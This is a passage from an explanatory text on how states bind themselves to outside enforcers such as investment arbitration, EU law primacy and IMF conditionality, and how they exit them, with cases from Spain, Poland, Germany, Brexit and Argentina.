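Ecuador's return was less complete. Its 2008 constitution bars treaties that submit the state to international arbitration in contractual or commercial disputes with private parties, and the government ended its remaining investment treaties in 2017. President Guillermo Lasso brought the country back into ICSID in 2021, but this did not revive the treaties. In April 2024 President Daniel Noboa asked voters to approve international arbitration for investment disputes, and about 65 percent voted no.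 Ecuador belongs to ICSID, but investors need the state's consent to bring a case there, and the constitution still restricts the government's power to give it.

### Ending the treaties

India never joined ICSID, but it had signed more than 70 investment treaties. In 2011 a tribunal ordered it to compensate an Australian mining company because Indian courts had taken more than nine years over a dispute. Larger claims followed, including several over retroactive taxes. From 2016 India served notice to end its treaties with 58 countries and offered replacements based on a new model, which requires investors to spend five years seeking a remedy in India before going to arbitration. India has since accepted three years in its treaty with the United Arab Emirates.

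In Europe the main target was the Energy Charter Treaty, which dozens of states signed in the 1990s to protect energy investments. Critics objected that it also protected coal, oil and gas, so governments that phased these out might have to compensate companies. Italy left in 2016, followed by France, Germany and Poland in December 2023, and Luxembourg and Slovenia in 2024. Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and the European Union itself left in 2025.

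The treaty's *sunset clause* protects investments already made for 20 years after a state leaves, so existing investors lost little at first. Spain's exit took effect on 17 April 2025, so a solar farm that a Japanese company built there in 2010 has protection until 17 April 2045. If Spain cut its payments in 2034, the company could still file a claim for that farm, but not for one it started in 2026. If the older farm closes in 2040 after 30 years, the treaty will have protected it for its whole life.

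Italy could still face claims under the Energy Charter Treaty after leaving it. In 2017, soon after Italy's exit, the British oil company Rockhopper filed a claim because Italy had refused it permission to drill off the Adriatic coast. Rockhopper won €190 million plus interest in 2022, but a committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the exit.

A sunset clause therefore gives a solar company no reason to panic when a state gives notice, because the treaty still protects its existing investment. Savers under a currency peg have no such protection and have to flee before a devaluation, which takes effect immediately. However, the clause also means that voters who elect a government to end a treaty may wait two decades for the full result. States can shorten the wait only if their treaty partners agree. In 2024 the EU and 26 of its members declared that the clause does not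 apply among themselves, but investors from Japan or Switzerland can still rely on it.

### Collecting from Spain

In 2007 Spain promised high, fixed payments for electricity from new solar and wind farms. The subsidies became very expensive, and between 2010 and 2014 the government cut them, including for existing farms. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026) counts 52 claims against Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, of which Spain has lost 27. It reports between 15 and 24 unpaid awards, worth about $1.5 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the amount owed at more than €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs.

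Unlike Argentina, Spain has an outside authority, the EU, telling it not to pay. A government that has bound itself to two enforcers can use one as a reason to disobey the other. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty to take another member state to arbitration. The European Commission considers payment of such awards an illegal subsidy, and Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) describes the Commission's order that Spain not pay Antin, one of the winning investors, or anyone who buys Antin's award.

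To collect an award, the winner needs a court to recognise it, which ICSID members have promised to do, and then to seize the state's property. The ICSID Convention leaves each country's rules on state immunity from seizure in place. Courts generally won't seize another state's embassies or warships, so creditors have to look for property that the state uses for business. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed creditors to demand information about a state's assets anywhere in the world. The creditor in that case, a hedge fund's subsidiary, had won eleven debt-collection actions against Argentina without collecting anything.

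Investors with awards against Spain have had the most success enforcing them outside the EU. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million on four awards, and in February 2026 a Singapore court upheld enforcement of an award of about €290 million, according to Pérez-Llorca's *Arbitration News febrero 2026* (2026). In August a US judge let two investors begin seizing Spanish assets to satisfy an award of more than $156 million, according to Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says* (2026).

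Inside the EU, Spain has mostly blocked its creditors, and a Swedish court declared one award invalid. But *Dutch Order Enforcing Award Tests Spain's Immunity Shield* (Galvez, 2026) reports that a court in The Hague allowed Eurus to enforce its award in March 2026. Eurus is Japanese, so the objection to claims between EU members does not apply to it. The largest seizure also took place inside the EU. Eurocontrol, which is based in Brussels, collects airline fees for European governments. The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire* reports that Belgian courts froze €482.4 million that Eurocontrol was due to pass on to Spain's air-traffic company, after a fund with an unpaid 2019 award went to court.

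India gave in much sooner. In December 2020 the British oil company Cairn won a $1.2 billion award against India over a retroactive tax. Cairn sued in New York to make Air India liable for the debt, and a French court let it freeze Indian government property in Paris. In August 2021 India repealed the tax, and it later refunded Cairn about $1 billion. The amount was small for India, the tax was already unpopular with investors, and no other authority was forbidding payment. Spain owes more, has the Commission's support, and can borrow cheaply despite the unpaid awards, so it lacks the motive that led Argentina to settle in 2016.

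### Promises that later governments regret

Supporters of arbitration point out that the alternatives were often worse. Porzecanski recalls that investors once had to ask their own governments for help, which could mean trade sanctions or even warships. National courts may also side with their government. Silván and Manzanedo (2025) note in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that Spanish courts dismissed virtually all investors' claims over the renewable-energy cuts. Investors don't always win in arbitration either. By UNCTAD's count, states had won about 37 percent of the cases concluded by the end of 2023 and investors about 28 percent, with most of the rest settled or discontinued.

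The Spanish cases also illustrate one of the critics' complaints, that the system gives foreigners rights that citizens lack. A Spanish family that had put its savings into solar panels lost income under the same reforms but could not use the treaty against its own government. Poulsen, in *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*, raises another objection, that arbitrators have often been private commercial lawyers, who may be the wrong people to judge public regulation. The CMS case strengthens this objection, since nobody could correct even the errors the committee identified. An appeals court could correct such errors without abolishing arbitration, though it would make cases longer and more expensive.

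Statistics can help show whether the treaties attract enough investment to justify their cost, but they can't settle whether one government should be able to bind the next for decades. Próspera says Honduras guaranteed its legal regime for 50 years. Honduran and foreign campaigners, in a statement published by the Institute for Policy Studies (2026), argue that ICSID threatens the state's ability to act in the public interest. Few investors would build a new town without a guarantee that outlasts elections. But the arbitrators must decide whether Honduras broke its obligations, and they have little room to consider whether the earlier government should have made such a promise.

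## European Union law and national constitutional courts

The EU's Court of Justice has a stronger tool than an investment tribunal's order to pay compensation, because national judges will set aside a national law if the Court's reading of EU law requires it. They do so under *primacy*, the principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law.

The primacy of EU law over national law began with a dispute over an electricity bill. Italy nationalized its power industry in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the nationalized companies, told a Milan judge that the nationalization broke the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The judge asked the European Court of Justice what the treaty meant. The Italian government called the request "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge only had to apply Italian law. *Judgment of the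 Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) held that the member states had accepted a common legal system on a basis of reciprocity, so none could override it with a later law of its own. The court said that joining had brought "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights".

The original treaty did not say that European law takes primacy over national law, and *Costa and the Primacy of Union Law* points out that the treaties still don't, although governments acknowledged primacy in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007. The European Court of Justice, as the external enforcer, therefore created an important part of its own authority, and national courts have objected to this ever since.

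If a Spanish importer thinks a tax breaks EU law, it can sue in a Spanish court, and the judge can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Spanish judge, not the Court of Justice, then applies the answer and, if necessary, disregards the tax law. A government that wants to resist has to disobey its own courts, which is harder than ignoring foreign ones. Companies and citizens also find breaches that the European Commission would miss. But the system works less well when a country's constitutional court tells its judges not to follow the Court of Justice.

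### Germany's conditional acceptance

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first set conditions in 1974. A German trading company had forfeited a deposit of 17,026 marks because it had not used all of its licence to export 20,000 tons of ground maize. The Court of Justice upheld the deposit rule, and a Frankfurt court then asked the constitutional court whether the rule violated basic rights under the German constitution.

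The ruling became known as Solange I, after the German for "as long as". According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974), German judges could ask the court to check Community rules against German basic rights as long as the Community had no comparable list of rights adopted by a parliament. The court could declare a rule inapplicable in Germany, but not invalid. The company lost anyway, because the court found that the deposit violated no right.

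In Solange II (1986), the court said it would stop these checks as long as the Court of Justice generally protected basic rights to a similar standard. Alter (2025) notes in *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy* that the court had begun to retreat well before the Community met the original conditions. In 1987 it also ruled against Germany's top tax court, which had refused to follow the Court of Justice, and held that such a refusal could violate a citizen's rights under the German constitution.

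The next dispute was more about power than rights. In 1993 the German court approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, but held that EU acts would not apply in Germany if they went beyond the powers it had transferred. The judge who wrote it told Alter that the ruling was a message to the Court of Justice to stop undermining state sovereignty. Banana importers tried to use the ruling against EU import limits. The German court left one case undecided for four years, and in 2000 it again declined to review EU law unless the general protection of rights fell too low.

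In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also approved the Lisbon Treaty, reasoning that the EU remained an association of sovereign states and could not decide the extent of its own powers. The court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) sets out two checks. In *ultra vires* review, the court asks whether an EU body has exceeded its powers. In identity review, it asks whether an EU act violates the core of the German constitution, which even the German parliament can't amend. A year later the court limited *ultra vires* review. It would let the EU's Court of Justice rule first and step in only if the breach was obvious and shifted power significantly from the member states to the EU.

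### The bond-purchase ruling

By November 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation toward 2 percent. Several Germans complained that this exceeded the ECB's powers. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2018, but on 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had acted beyond their powers (ultra vires).

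In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the ECB on the fairly narrow ground that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation target against side effects on savers, tenants, banks and government budgets, and that the Court of Justice had not made it do so. The German court did not find that the ECB had illegally financed governments.

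Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered the German government and parliament to press the ECB for a proper assessment. The Bundesbank had to stop taking part in the bond-buying programme within three months and plan to sell its bonds, unless the ECB adopted a new decision that justified the purchases.

This was awkward for the ECB because EU law forbids it to take instructions from national authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) describes how the two sides avoided a confrontation. The ECB discussed the benefits and drawbacks at its June meeting. The Bundesbank then passed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry, and members of parliament could read them in a secure office. On 2 July parliament said it was satisfied, so the Bundesbank could continue. In April 2021 the German court rejected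 two requests to enforce the ruling more strictly, partly because the government and parliament had wide discretion in how to comply.

The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 over a ruling by its constitutional court, and closed them that December. *All's well that ends well?* (Giegerich, 2021) quotes the Commission's reasons for closing the case: Germany had affirmed the primacy of EU law, accepted that the Court of Justice's decisions were final, and promised to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent another such ruling. But the government can't tell independent judges how to rule, and the German court never withdrew its claim to review EU acts.

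### Poland

Germany's constitutional court acted against its government's wishes, whereas Poland's acted after the government had changed it. After the nationalist party Law and Justice won the 2015 election, parliament elected three judges to seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled. A year later the Tribunal chose its president through an irregular procedure, in which eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote. The government also gained more control over how Poland appointed and disciplined other judges.

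The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend a Supreme Court chamber that disciplined judges, and held that Polish courts could check whether other judges had been lawfully appointed. In July 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal refused to accept such orders. On 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice read them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also denied Polish courts the power to check judges' appointments.

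The German court had asked the ECB to justify one policy, but the Polish judgments threatened the whole EU legal system, because an importer can't rely on EU law if the government can punish the judge who applies it.

Later that month the Court of Justice imposed a fine of €1 million a day for keeping the disciplinary chamber running. It halved the fine in April 2023, and the fine ended that June after costing Poland more than €500 million. The Commission collected the money by deducting it from EU payments to Poland, whereas Spain's creditors have had to search the world for assets to seize. But €1 million a day was less than a tenth of 1 percent of Polish output, and the government could afford it. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disobeying a judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary has treated the fine almost as a price for keeping its rules, and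 has let the Commission deduct the money.

Poland had far more to lose from the Commission's decision to withhold other EU funds, which eventually affected up to €137 billion. In 2022 Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber with a new one, but this was not enough to release the money. Withholding funds works best against countries that receive a lot from the EU budget. It would put much less pressure on Germany, which pays in more than it gets back.

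Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a pro-European government. The Commission cleared the way for the funds in February 2024, largely because of a plan to restore judicial independence. Most of the disputed laws were still in force, and according to DW's *ECJ rules Polish top court breached EU's fundamental values* (2025), two successive presidents blocked attempts to reverse the changes. The Commission therefore gave up most of its leverage over Poland before Poland changed its laws, though withholding the money would have punished a government that wanted to comply.

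In Commission v Poland, on 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal's 2021 decisions had broken EU law and that, because of the irregular appointments, the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. The Court held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity as an excuse, since it had freely joined a union based on the rule of law. A national court that doubted whether the EU had acted within its powers could refer the question to the Court of Justice but could not decide it alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) summarizes the judgment.

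Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as a general rule that neither identity review nor ultra vires review can override primacy. If so, it also rejects what the German court has claimed since 2009. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). The judgment imposed no fine, and the Commission would have to bring a second case to seek one.

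The judgment could not replace the Tribunal's judges. Parliament elected new ones in 2026, but they had to take an oath before President Karol Nawrocki, who refused to receive several of them. Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026) reports that he did accept one judge's oath in July. On 30 October a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal amid protests and riots. Jaraczewski's *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026) reports that one of them suspended the Tribunal's president and vice-president for 30 days for obstructing its work.

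The Tribunal held its first meeting after this takeover on 3 November. Tusk's government had refused to publish the old Tribunal's rulings. Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026) reports that on 18 November three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings are valid even if unpublished. The Court of Justice had found in 2023 that judges of one of those chambers did not form an independent court. Five years after the October 2021 judgment, Poles still disagreed about which judges could lawfully interpret their constitution.

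### Slovakia's amendment

Slovakia's challenge came from parliament, which amended the constitution in September 2025 with exactly the 90 votes required. The amendment recognizes only two sexes and reserves matters of national identity to Slovakia, especially "cultural and ethical" questions such as marriage, family and education. It took effect on 1 November. The Commission opened proceedings the same month, arguing that the amendment let Slovak authorities choose which EU law to apply.

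Slovak courts could still interpret the amendment to avoid a conflict with EU law. But in November 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a Polish case, that member states must recognize same-sex marriages that EU citizens lawfully entered while living in another member state. If a same-sex Slovak couple who married while living in Germany asked for recognition at home, a Slovak judge might have to choose between EU law and the amended constitution.

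### Who should have the last word?

Supporters of primacy argue that equality among the members depends on it. If Slovakia can exempt its family law, France can exempt its farms and Germany its banks, and each would still expect the others to obey. The German court partly accepts this. In 2020 it warned that EU law could stop being applied uniformly if every state's courts could readily decide whether EU acts were valid. But it also feared that, without any outside check, EU bodies could expand their powers through interpretation instead of asking the members to amend the treaties.

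Germany's Constitutional Court calls the member states the "Masters of the Treaties" because the EU has only the powers they gave it. They can amend the treaties if they all agree. But this does not explain why one state's court should have its reading of the treaties prevail over those of the 26 other members. A state that can't accept the common reading can seek an amendment or leave.

*Constitutional pluralists* prefer to leave the question of final authority open. They argue that national and European courts each have a legitimate claim to it, so each should take the other's concerns seriously and avoid a confrontation. German practice from 1974 to 2010 fits this description fairly well. The legal scholars R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech object that pluralism gives respectable language to governments that have captured their courts. A pluralist can reply that a captured court deserves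 no deference, but someone still has to decide which courts are captured, as the Court of Justice did in Poland's case.

### Did defiance discipline the Court?

After Solange I, the Court of Justice built up a body of case law on basic rights, and citizens began electing the European Parliament directly in 1979. Alter argues that German pressure helped bring about such improvements, though she acknowledges it was not the only cause. The Court had also begun developing this case law before the German threat, and the German judges themselves wrote in 1974 that its decisions had been favourable to basic rights.

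Italy is a better test because the Court of Justice had to revisit its own ruling. In 2015 it told Italian judges to ignore time limits on prosecuting serious tax fraud if the limits let too many offenders escape. In 2017 Italy's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice to reconsider, and warned that it might refuse to apply a ruling that made criminal law unpredictable. The Court of Justice replied later that year that Italian judges could keep the time limits where ignoring them would violate the principle that criminal law must be predictable.

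The bond-purchase ruling achieved less, since the ECB explained itself more fully but kept buying bonds. The ruling also gave other governments an argument. Morawiecki praised it as one of the most important judgments in the EU's history, and the next year he asked the Polish Tribunal for a ruling of its own. The German ruling made it harder to call Poland's position unthinkable, although it did not cause the Polish dispute, which had begun in 2015.

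Threatening to defy the Court seems most useful when the Court can meet the demand and still do its job. It could protect defendants' rights in Italy without giving up the primacy of EU law, but satisfying the Polish Tribunal would have meant letting a government control the judges who apply that law.

### Brexit

Britain chose open exit. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a state that gives notice leaves after two years, with or without an agreement, unless all the other members agree to extend the deadline. Britain voted to leave in June 2016 and gave notice on 29 March 2017, before its government had decided what it wanted.

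The deadline favoured the EU. Without a deal, Britain would overnight have faced new trade barriers with a market that bought more than two-fifths of its exports, while the other members depended much less on Britain. The other members refused to discuss trade until Britain had made progress on its debts to the EU budget, the rights of EU citizens living in Britain and the Irish border. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Britain could cancel its notice without the others' consent, but the ruling helped only if Britain was willing to stay. After three extensions, Britain left on 31 January 2020 and followed EU rules until the end of that year.

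The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expects leaving the EU to make British productivity 4 percent lower in the long run. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate a larger loss, with output 6 to 8 percent lower by 2025 and investment 12 to 18 percent lower. They compared Britain with similar economies, and British firms more affected by Brexit with those less affected. As with the studies of Ecuador, the result depends partly on which countries are used for comparison, and the pandemic complicates any estimate.

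Even a 6 percent loss would exceed £180 billion a year, compared with Britain's earlier net payment to the EU budget of roughly £9 billion a year. This exit cost built up slowly, as companies invested less and exported fewer goods than they would have inside the EU. Leaving a currency peg can ruin banks within days, but Britain faced no comparable crisis that might have forced it to reconsider.

Some of Britain's obligations survived its exit from the EU. Britain agreed to pay about £30 billion net, with small payments for EU staff pensions continuing for decades. EU citizens who had settled in Britain kept their rights, and British courts can refer questions about many of these rights to the Court of Justice in cases that begin before the end of 2028. Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on goods, so that Ireland needs no customs border. In 2023 the Court fined Britain €32 million for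 being too slow to stop private boats in Northern Ireland from using lower-taxed fuel meant for other uses.

In May 2025 Britain agreed in principle to follow EU food standards again, including future changes, in return for easier trade. It would have no vote on the standards, and the Court of Justice would be the final authority on what they mean.

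## Governments that invite IMF conditions

Most governments accept IMF conditions to get a loan, much as Britain accepted EU food standards to get easier trade. But some have signed IMF agreements when they had plenty of foreign exchange. They wanted the conditions themselves, which they expected would help them defeat opponents at home.

The IMF's first credit lines typically carried no policy conditions. According to the IMF's *Lending for Adjustment and Growth*, part of its official history, Peru accepted the first one with conditions in 1954. Peru agreed not to draw on the credit if, among other things, it changed how it intervened in the currency market. Two years later, the IMF let Chile draw only a set amount every 30 days.

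Today a government lists its promises in a letter of intent. If it breaks a *performance criterion*, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit, it needs a waiver to get the next instalment. The IMF's Executive Board can keep paying without a waiver if the government misses a *structural benchmark*, such as passing a new pension law.

### Foreign pressure as a domestic weapon

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreigners and with legislators, parties and unions at home, and a deal has to satisfy both groups. A finance minister can use resistance at home to get better terms abroad, by saying that parliament would never pass a harsher budget. Putnam noted that leaders can also use foreign pressure to overcome resistance at home. In the 1970s, Italian conservatives used the IMF's demands to win measures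 they could not have won otherwise.

In *The IMF and Economic Development*, Vreeland (2003) used this idea to explain why a government would sign an agreement it could refuse. In most countries the finance minister can sign a letter of intent without asking the legislature, but the legislature still has to pass the tax laws promised in the letter. Once the letter is signed, blocking those laws becomes riskier, because a failed programme can scare off investors and end talks with creditors.

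Suppose a president's opponents would lose 5 from a tax rise. Without an IMF agreement, they block it and lose nothing. If the president has promised the tax rise to the IMF and the opponents would now lose 7 by blocking it, they do better to pass it and lose 5. They would have preferred no agreement, but they had no say in it. If they would lose only 4 by blocking the tax rise, they still block it, and the country also has a failed IMF programme.

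A president who invites IMF conditions also takes a risk, because opponents can accuse the government of selling out to foreigners. Vreeland calls this a sovereignty cost. It is probably lower just after an election, or in a country whose earlier governments also went to the IMF.

### Uruguay in 1990

Luis Alberto Lacalle became president of Uruguay in March 1990, planning to raise taxes, cut spending and sell state companies. He had personally won only 22 percent of the vote, and his party held 40 percent of the seats in Congress. Labour leaders promised him "not one day of truce".

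Uruguay did not need a loan. It had a balance-of-payments surplus and reserves that covered 7.7 months of imports, compared with 3.7 months in the rest of Latin America. Yet less than two weeks into his term, Lacalle announced that he was preparing an IMF agreement, which would require higher sales, income and import taxes. In July his government said it had secured the deal, though it did not sign until December. Uruguay then drew less than 10 percent of the $136.7 million available.

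The budget moved from a deficit of 3 percent of GDP in 1989 to a surplus of 0.37 percent in 1990. Lacalle had less success with other reforms. Congress approved the sale of the state telephone company, but opponents forced a referendum, and about 70 percent of voters voted to repeal the law. He also failed to pass the social security reform that the agreement called for.

Vreeland credits the IMF with much of the improvement in the budget, but the timing makes this hard to prove. The agreement took effect on 12 December, so for most of the year the IMF had no instalments to withhold. Legislators may have passed the taxes because they feared spoiling the coming deal. But Lacalle was also newly elected and had a loose coalition with another large party, which might have been enough to pass them without the IMF.

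### A tied hand or a scapegoat

A government can also blame the IMF for policies it would have adopted anyway. This works even if there is no penalty for refusing, as long as voters believe that the IMF insisted. To show that conditions tie hands, we need cases where opponents accepted the policies because of what they would lose by refusing.

Uruguay in 1991 is better evidence of this. The government wanted to buy back foreign debt with $865 million in loans from two development banks, but the IMF withheld its approval of the loans while Congress was considering new taxes and wage adjustments. Legislators could see that refusing these measures might mean losing the loans, and the budget surplus rose to 0.91 percent of GDP that year.

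Nigerian officials admitted in 1983 that "the whole idea of bringing in the IMF is to get the alibis" they needed to persuade politicians. President Shehu Shagari could not agree terms with the IMF, mainly because he refused to devalue, and the army overthrew him that December. The military regime had no legislature to persuade, and Vreeland (2004), in *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements*, writes that even without an IMF agreement it then decreed most of the reforms Shagari had wanted.

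Vreeland also tested the idea on 179 countries from 1975 to 1996. He counted each country's *veto players*, meaning the executive plus any legislative chambers or coalition parties that can block a change in policy. After adjusting for income per head, he estimated the chance that a country was in an IMF programme:

| Veto players | Chance of being in a programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 34% |
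| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 35% |

We would expect the rise if leaders use the IMF against domestic opponents. Vreeland attributes the fall at the end to the IMF being less willing to sign with governments that cannot deliver reforms. But leaders who share power also tend to face competitive elections, which give them more use for a scapegoat. We therefore cannot separate the two motives as well with the statistics as with the withheld loans of 1991.

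### Do the programmes help?

A president who gets reforms past Congress may still be passing the wrong ones. In Vreeland's data for 79 countries from 1970 to 1990, growth was 2.35 percentage points a year lower during IMF programmes than outside them. This gap mostly reflects the selection effect. When researchers compared countries with similar debts and reserves, the harm usually disappeared. But they cannot observe a government's determination to reform, which may affect both whether it signs an IMF agreement and how fast its economy grows.

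Przeworski and Vreeland (2000), in *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth*, tried to correct for this. They first estimated how likely each government and the IMF were to want an agreement, based on factors such as the country's reserves. A country that signed despite a low estimated likelihood probably had some unmeasured reason. They then estimated how such unmeasured reasons were related to growth and removed their influence. After this correction, programmes still lowered growth for as long as they lasted. Countries grew faster once they left, but no faster than if they had never joined.

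Dreher (2004) used a similar correction and also found that programmes reduce growth, with weak evidence that complying with the conditions softens the damage. In *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, Bas and Stone (2013) used a model that lets a government anticipate whether the IMF will accept its application. They found that the governments keenest to join had the worst prospects. After allowing for this, they found that the average programme instead raised growth in the short term. They got the same result with Vreeland's data, so the disagreement is about how to model the decision to sign.

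The wider literature is just as divided. Bas and Stone cite a review of twelve studies published between 2000 and 2008. Two found a significant benefit and seven found significant harm. Balima and Sokolova, in *IMF programs and economic growth*, collected 994 estimates from 36 studies. The average effect on growth was positive, but the estimates varied widely. Kuruc (2018), in *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?*, compared financial crises with and without IMF loans and found that the loans produced large short-run gains in output.

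Several of these results may be compatible. An emergency loan can prevent a collapse within months, while a country may spend years under conditions that are badly chosen or that it never carries out. Bas and Stone point out that conditions have little time to work in a programme's first year, so any early effect must come from the money or from investors' reactions to it. A short-run benefit is therefore no evidence that tying a government's hands helps growth.

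### Why the IMF kept paying Argentina

The tied-hands argument assumes that the IMF will stop paying. The Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (Takagi, Cohen and colleagues, 2004) explains why it often didn't.

The programmes were weak from the start. The first three agreements after 1991 included only two structural reforms as performance criteria, and the next two included none. IMF staff objected, but management overruled them. When reforms later stalled, the IMF therefore had few broken conditions to justify leaving.

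In the first quarter of 2001 Argentina's federal deficit was 3.1 billion pesos, against a limit of 2.1 billion. The IMF's Board unanimously granted waivers on 21 May and released $1.2 billion. An internal IMF task force had warned a few weeks earlier that avoiding a full-blown crisis seemed "unlikely, though not impossible". The directors had serious doubts too, but they worried about other emerging economies, and one said that nobody had proposed a less costly strategy.

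Argentina's deficit for the first half of the year was 5.3 billion pesos. This was above the original limit of 4.9 billion but below an adjusted limit of 5.5 billion, so the country officially met the target.

During the summer, Argentine officials announced that more help was coming. Neither the IMF nor the large governments behind it denied this, and IMF staff then feared that refusing would set off an attack on the peso. When senior staff met about a week before the decision, most opposed a bigger loan, and even the optimists put the chance of success at 20 to 30 percent. Management went ahead, partly because it feared a backlash in Latin America if the IMF abandoned a country that had been in its programmes for a decade. On 7 September the Board added $8 billion and made $5 billion available immediately. Two directors abstained, which is rare.

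The IMF's own money was also at risk. Staff projected that 34 percent of Argentina's public debt payments in 2002 would be owed to the IMF. Only a few directors raised this, so it does not seem to have been their main concern.

In December, the deficit was on course to exceed the annual limit of $6.5 billion by $2.6 billion, and the IMF finally withheld a $1.3 billion payment. The peg ended about a month later.

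Even a small chance of success can justify a loan. Suppose a collapse would cost 100, and a further loan that costs 10 has a 25 percent chance of preventing it. Lending lowers the expected cost to 85. But if delay raises the cost of a collapse to 120, the expected cost with the loan is 100, so lending is no better than refusing. Takagi and colleagues think the IMF paid too little attention to the cost of delay. By the time the IMF stopped lending, billions of dollars that could have softened Argentina's exit from the peg had been spent trying to prevent it.

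The IMF thus has a time-inconsistency problem of its own. Before lending, it wants the borrower to believe that it will stop the payments if the borrower misses its targets. Once the borrower has missed them, stopping the payments may cause the crisis the loan was meant to prevent. A borrower that knows this has less reason to meet its targets. The threat is more believable before the IMF has lent much, as when El Salvador scaled back its bitcoin law to get a loan.

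Takagi and colleagues recommend "stop-loss rules", which would define in advance what counts as a failed strategy. Such rules could help, but the Board that adopts them can also waive them.

The IMF often stops paying. Bas and Stone cite an IMF-sponsored study in which 70 percent of programmes were interrupted because governments had not carried out the conditions. A later study found that 93 percent of the countries that took part in programmes over a decade had an interruption. The threat is therefore real, but it frequently fails to secure compliance. Each country also counts equally in these figures, whereas Vreeland argues that the IMF is tougher on small countries than on those whose troubles could spread.

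### Leaving the IMF's programmes and coming back

Argentina repaid everything it owed the IMF, about $9.5 billion, in January 2006. President Néstor Kirchner used the central bank's reserves and presented the payment as a way to escape the IMF's influence. Argentina remained a member but had openly exited conditionality. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for publishing unreliable inflation figures, but it had no loan to suspend and little else to threaten the country with.

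Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, went back to the IMF in 2018, when private lenders were pulling out of the country. The IMF approved $50 billion and soon raised this to about $57 billion, the largest loan in its history. It had paid out about $44 billion by the time Macri lost the 2019 election, and his successor, Alberto Fernández, declined the rest. Argentina could not repay on schedule, so in March 2022 the IMF approved a new programme of about $44 billion, mainly to cover payments on the old loan. Argentina missed targets in 2023, after a drought ruined much of its harvest. The IMF's board waived them and released $7.5 billion that August.

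A 2021 law had meanwhile restricted the executive power that Vreeland's theory depends on by requiring Argentina's Congress to approve IMF programmes. In 2022 part of Fernández's coalition voted against the programme, and he needed opposition votes to pass it. President Javier Milei authorized the next programme in 2025 by emergency decree. Such a decree stays in force unless both chambers reject it, and the lower house upheld this one.

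Argentina's 2025 programme is worth $20 billion, and the IMF paid $12 billion of it at the outset. Argentina missed an early reserves target and got a waiver that July. Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, reports that the goal for the 2026 budget surplus before interest fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of GDP ahead of the third review. Easing a target can be sensible when circumstances change, but it makes a government's compliance record harder to interpret.

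IMF staff approved the third review in late October 2026. El Ágora Digital's *El FMI aprobó la revisión técnica, pero patea el próximo desembolso* (2026) reports that they approved it despite missed targets, but Arbia (2026), in *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación*, writes that Argentina had met its targets for the budget and reserves. As in June 2001, whether Argentina met its targets may depend on which version of them one uses. The day after the approval, the IMF urged the government to keep to its programme, according to MercoPress' *The IMF urges Argentina to “stay the course” despite doubts over growth* (2026).

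The IMF's Board still has to approve the next payment to Argentina, of about $900 million. La Capital's *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Board would meet in the middle of the month. Argentina owes the IMF more than $50 billion, far more than any other country does, so refusing the payment could endanger a much larger sum.

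## Cross-country evidence on credibility and exit

Argentina's history is well documented because so much went wrong there. To learn how outside commitments usually turn out, researchers must also study countries where nothing dramatic happened, so they compare many countries over many years. Governments choose whether to commit, so the selection effect complicates all these comparisons.

### Reading credibility from inflation

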